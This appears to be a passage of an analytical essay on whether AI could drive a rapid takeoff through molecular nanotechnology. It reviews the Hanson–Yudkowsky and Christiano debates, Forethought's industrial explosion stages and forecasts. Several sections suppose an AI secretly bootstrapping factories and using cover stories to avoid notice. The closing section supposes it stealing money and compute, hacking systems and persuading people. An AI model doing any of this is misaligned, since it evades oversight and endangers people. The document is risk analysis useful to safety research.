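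An AI can benefit quickly from rewriting its own software or renting more computers, but a better chip design doesn't help it until somebody builds a factory to make the chip. Suppose each round of improvement makes the next one 10% bigger. The improvements then double in size after a little over seven rounds. That takes about a week if a round lasts a day, but 22 years if each round needs a new chip factory that takes three years to build. A nanofactory that could make new chips within days would let the AI benefit quickly from many hardware improvements too.

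Yudkowsky described three possibilities. In an "intelligence fizzle", *k* is below 1 because each further gain takes exponentially more computing power, and AI changes little. If *k* is slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up the growth of the whole economy. If prompt *k* is well above 1, the first AI to pass that point improves very quickly, and by the time the easy improvements run out, it is intelligent enough to develop molecular nanotechnology using mail-order proteins and build faster processors.

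In that last case software starts the explosion, and nanotechnology only prolongs it. Nanotechnology would make the most difference in a case between these, where software improvements alone taper off but software and hardware improvements together keep growing. The speed of AI progress would then depend on how long it takes to make new hardware, and a nanofactory could cut that from years to days. In a fizzle, nanotechnology might make computers much cheaper without producing a takeoff.

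Yudkowsky's main evidence for high returns was human evolution. If each gain in intelligence were exponentially harder, one might expect the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans to have taken ten times as long as the step before it, but it didn't. People have also built science and industry without being able to enlarge or speed up their brains, whereas an AI could do both. These are reasonable arguments about thinking, but they don't cover how long a physical experiment takes. An AI could get very high returns on improving itself and much lower returns on improving molecular tools.

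One of his milestones has also arrived out of order. In the 2013 scenario, an AI solves protein structure prediction after rapidly improving itself. AlphaFold 2, a specialised program that could not improve itself, did so in 2020. The result spread to laboratories around the world instead of giving one AI a private advantage.

### Whether one group could do it alone

Hanson thought this kind of spreading is normal. In the 2008 debate he imagined UberTool, a company that improves a set of tools, uses them to improve one another, and keeps the results secret until it can dominate most industries. Bootstrapping to a nanofactory in private would be much the same plan. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team showed the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to the public in 1968. Engelbart understood that computers could help people build better computer tools,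 and he had a skilled team working on this. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and never came to dominate any industry. Hanson thought Engelbart didn't take over because good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of makers and users.

Hanson also regarded the self-sufficient nanofactory as one of many "dreams of autarky", his term for futurists' recurring expectation that small groups could manage without the rest of the economy. Drexler's factory would have to automate everything in one device, including quality control, waste handling and error recovery. When Hanson first wrote this in 1999, he thought such automation would require AI far beyond anything then available. That part of his objection is much weaker now that AI has advanced.

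He also argued from the cost of factories. When a plant handles bulk materials, its output tends to grow with its volume but its cost with its surface area. A plant with 1,000 times the output therefore costs about 100 times as much, so each unit costs a tenth as much to make, and big plants that trade with one another outcompete small independent ones. This scaling fits tanks and pipes better than the inside of a nanofactory, where arrays of small machines fill the volume and doubling the output takes about twice as many machines. It would still apply to purifying the raw materials and cooling the factory.

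Yudkowsky agreed that most technologies leave their owners dependent on other people. Engelbart, for example, couldn't improve the chips he bought from Intel. But a group with a mature nanofactory can make its own machines, chips and solar cells, and apply each improvement to all of them. If AI minds do the research at 10,000 times human speed, a lead of fifty minutes gives them nearly a year of extra thinking.

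He was more cautious about nanotechnology than his later writing might suggest. He thought countries might reach it gradually together, because machines can be partly self-copying. A factory might make 25%, 50% or 90% of itself and still need an expensive computer chip from outside. He also thought that getting self-copying machines a week before anyone else might not be enough to take over the world, because the owner would still have to design weapons or other useful products. He considered *Nanosystems* properly cautious except about debugging, where it assumed that a failed part would always fail visibly, at once and without side effects. He called the competitive landscape for nanotechnology "somewhat steep", meaning that a leader could pull ahead if nobody shared results, and kept the word "cliffs" for AI.

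Partial self-copying supports both sides of the argument. If a factory can make 90% of a copy of itself, measured by cost, a fixed budget for the remaining parts buys ten times as many factories. At 99% it buys a hundred times as many, and at 99.9% a thousand. Each step is useful, as Hanson would expect, and a rival only slightly behind in technology still gets some benefit. But most of the gain comes from the last few percent, and the budget stops limiting growth only when the factory can make all of its own parts.

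Today's bootstrapping is at Hanson's end of that scale. CBN, the Ottawa company, needs chemists to make every tool molecule, and protein designers rely on gene-synthesis companies and decades of published structures. Hanson listed conditions that let one competitor get far ahead, such as a design that depends on a few crucial choices, and conditions that prevent it, such as information leaks. Knowledge of protein design spreads easily because many of the programs are public. Mechanosynthesis depends more on a few crucial choices, like swapping the microscope's tip and surface, and CBN keeps its underlying data private. A lone winner is therefore more plausible in mechanosynthesis, though progress there is also much slower.

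Hanson saw a practical benefit in an AI's dependence on others, because the less local manufacturing is, the harder it will be for the AI to build what it needs unnoticed. Yudkowsky answered that a clever AI could invent cover stories for its orders. Those stories would work better for an order of a few proteins than for a project that needed vacuum equipment, new instruments and hundreds of deliveries.

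### Whether weaker versions come first

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano later took Hanson's side. He expects that before anyone has an incredibly powerful AI, somebody will have a slightly worse one that affects the world nearly as much. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) argued about his test for this, which is that world output will double over a four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, so people would have plenty of warning that something unusual was happening.

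Yudkowsky replied that a forerunner with 95% of the technology may have less than 10% of the impact. An almost critical nuclear pile existed an hour before Fermi's critical one, but it was useless as a power source. An AI might design nanofactories that weren't yet good enough to matter, and its owners might keep them secret to avoid attention. Regulation would also keep many useful inventions out of the economy. He therefore expected economic growth to stay on its usual path until an AI built a "nanosystem" and abruptly left that path.

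The disagreement is partly about degree. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano still gives a fast takeoff about one chance in three. He also names nuclear weapons as the best exception to his rule, in a passage quoted by a reader of *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*. Nuclear energy densities are far higher than chemical ones, and a chain reaction needs a large minimum amount of material.

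Self-copying has a similar threshold, since machines multiply only if each makes more than one working copy on average. Christiano's rule may therefore not fit bootstrapping well, even if every tool is only a little better than the one before. His argument works best when people want the weaker versions, as they do with designed proteins for medicine. Nobody has a commercial use for an 18-atom pattern on silicon, and Snodin expected few commercial applications for any of the early steps.

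But worthless early tools also make a jump less likely, because few people will pay to develop them. Engineers improved aircraft and computers quickly because customers bought the imperfect early versions. A molecular toolmaker without customers needs a patient sponsor. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the sponsor is an AI working toward the final product regardless of sales along the way. That AI would still have to learn what customers' use of the tools would have helped reveal, such as which parts wear out and which designs fail.

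Economic statistics could therefore miss molecular manufacturing until very late, but a specialist might notice it earlier. For example, Snodin knew of CBN's project in 2022, and titotal overlooked it a year later.

### Robot factories before nanotechnology

*The Industrial Explosion* (Hadshar and Davidson, 2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, gives a more detailed account of how physical power might grow in three stages. First, AI directs human workers, which Hadshar and Davidson think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers, and fully automated factories could copy themselves about once a year with present physical technology. The last stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build whatever physical limits allow. In a later conversation, *When will AI transform the physical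 world?*, Davidson and MacAskill call this stage atomically precise manufacturing and discuss the case for doubling times of about a week.

Ten doublings would multiply industry about a thousandfold. They would take 150 years at today's rate, ten years at the robot factories' rate, and ten weeks if industry doubled every week.

By Hanson's figures, the economy doubled about every 250,000 years among foragers and every thousand years among farmers, and it now doubles every fifteen years. The change to farming made growth about 250 times as fast, and the change to industry about 67 times. Another change on that scale would cut the doubling time to roughly three to twelve weeks. Annual doubling would be a smaller change than either, and weekly doubling a larger one. Two past transitions are too few to predict a third, but they show that a steep change in growth rates is not absurd in itself.

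Readers of *The Industrial Explosion* thought some of its estimates might be too low. One asked why the doubling times of living things should set an upper limit on speed, since evolution need not have found the fastest possible design. The objection is fair, and a cell's doubling time is also weak evidence about machines made of much stiffer materials. David Manheim argued that if the best workers are many times better than average, AI directing workers could raise output more than the paper assumed.

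In Forethought's order of events, molecular manufacturing plays no part in the early takeoff, when much of the struggle for power might happen. Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world combined. Suppose a country with a fifth of world output starts doubling its output every year while the others keep doubling theirs every fifteen years. It would overtake all the others together in a little over two years, if it could get enough raw materials. With weekly doubling it would take two weeks. Robots could therefore produce a decisive advantage without nanotechnology, but with yearly doubling, other countries would have years to copy them, buy them or object. Davidson and MacAskill also consider whether an authoritarian country might lose the race to build advanced AI but win the industrial race, in which case one country would lead in AI ability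 and another in physical power.

Drexler, who expects robotics and automated research to have much the same effects as nanotechnology, wrote in *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies* that "AI is pivotal; physical technologies are secondary". He is probably right for most policy questions, because a government preparing for thousandfold industrial growth faces many of the same problems whichever technology causes it. But it matters whether a takeoff lasts a year or a week, because governments don't pass laws or negotiate treaties within weeks.

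### What forecasters have expected

There are few published forecasts of when molecular manufacturing will arrive, and most are old. In 2015 Open Philanthropy reported that Drexler and Phoenix thought a form powerful enough to change society might be possible within a decade, given heavy investment and agreement on how to proceed. Philip Moriarty, Richard Jones and the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone expected it to take longer. The decade has passed and no one has built a nanofactory, but the forecast has not been properly tested because the investment was never made. Jones estimated that $150 million over ten years would significantly enlarge the field.

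Snodin gave the most detailed estimates, which he called "very made up and not stable". His definition of advanced nanotechnology is somewhat broader than Drexler's and covers any nanoscale machinery that can make a wide range of products cheaply and fast. He put the chance that such technology is possible at all at 20–70%, and guessed that if it is, it would most likely take until about 2110. He gave a 4–5% chance that it arrives by 2040, including a 1–2% chance that it does so without transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did.

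He reached the rest by multiplying a 16% chance of transformative AI by 2040, a 50% chance that the technology is possible, and a 40% chance that such an AI would then develop it by 2040, which gives about 3%. AI has advanced very quickly since 2022, and many people would now replace the 16% with a much higher number. At 75%, with the others unchanged, the result would be 15%. The 40% should probably be higher too, because an AI that arrives earlier has more time to develop the technology before 2040.

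The only newer forecast with a number for 2040 is very weak evidence. *Will atomically precise manufacturing systems be developed before 2040?*, a prediction market, stood at 59%, apparently based on the bets of three people and 27 units of play money. Its description also quotes Snodin's definition of a "core" system, which only has to assemble small molecules into useful products. That is far easier to achieve than a factory that makes large objects cheaply, and Snodin says a ribosome already meets the definition.

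| Forecaster | Year | Forecast | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson | 2013 | 100 to 300 years | Something roughly equivalent to advanced nanotechnology |
| Drexler and Phoenix | 2015 | Possibly within a decade | Heavy investment and an agreed path |
| Snodin | 2022 | Median of about 2110 | The technology is possible |
| Snodin | 2022 | 4–5% by 2040 | None |
| Titotal | 2023 | At least 60 years | Research continues at its 2023 rate |
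| Play-money market | After 2022 | 59% before 2040 | Possibly a much easier target |

Several of these forecasters assumed that people would do the research. Snodin also thought there would probably be a long period of obvious warning signs, and the people Open Philanthropy interviewed thought a close observer was very unlikely to be surprised unless a secret crash programme did the work. Snodin said he might be wrong if AI sped up the research or if work with scanning probes turned out to be much easier than it looked. Both have since begun to happen, the first in protein design and the second at CBN.

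### A short path, a long path or none

Suppose first that a sufficiently capable AI could go from today's tools to self-copying factories in weeks or a few months. It would then gain physical power soon after it became capable enough to build them. A company whose AI was three months ahead of its rivals' could have working factories three months before them, and if the factories doubled in number every day, that lead would be decisive. The AI would no longer need people to make its chips or run its power stations. Outsiders might see only some unusual orders and a busy laboratory, so most of the useful precautions would have to be in place before the AI started.

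A short path would be dangerous even if every AI did exactly what its owners wanted. Phoenix told Open Philanthropy that molecular manufacturing could cause an arms race or lead one country to use force to stop another from getting it. A belief that a rival was a few weeks from success could have the same effect, even if it was false.

If developing nanotechnology takes years even with excellent AI, AI ability would grow much faster than physical power. The AI might improve itself in weeks, because software improvements can take effect quickly, but it would then have to wait for experiments. If robot factories doubled every year, they would grow 32-fold in five years, so nanotechnology would arrive in a world that already had far more industry and more automated laboratories. It could still speed up growth sharply. Governments and rival companies would have time to notice the project and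 start their own, but the delay would protect people only if no AI or group had already gained a decisive advantage by other means.

It may also be impossible to reach advanced nanotechnology from existing tools, perhaps because soft machines can never build hard ones, or because too few reliable reactions exist to make a machine that can copy itself. Better computers would then have to come from ordinary chip factories, and physical growth would depend on robots or on living cells, which already copy themselves. AI ability could still rise quickly if software improvements were enough to sustain the rise.

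Many of the dangers would also remain. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, another Forethought publication, lists biological weapons and drone swarms beside nanotechnology, along with the risk that whoever controls a superintelligence takes power over everyone else. An AI could also steal money and computing power, break into other systems or persuade people to act for it, and none of that requires new manufacturing technology. As long as it needed people to run mines, chip factories and power stations, it would have a reason to keep them alive and cooperative, but that reason would weaken as robots took over those jobs.
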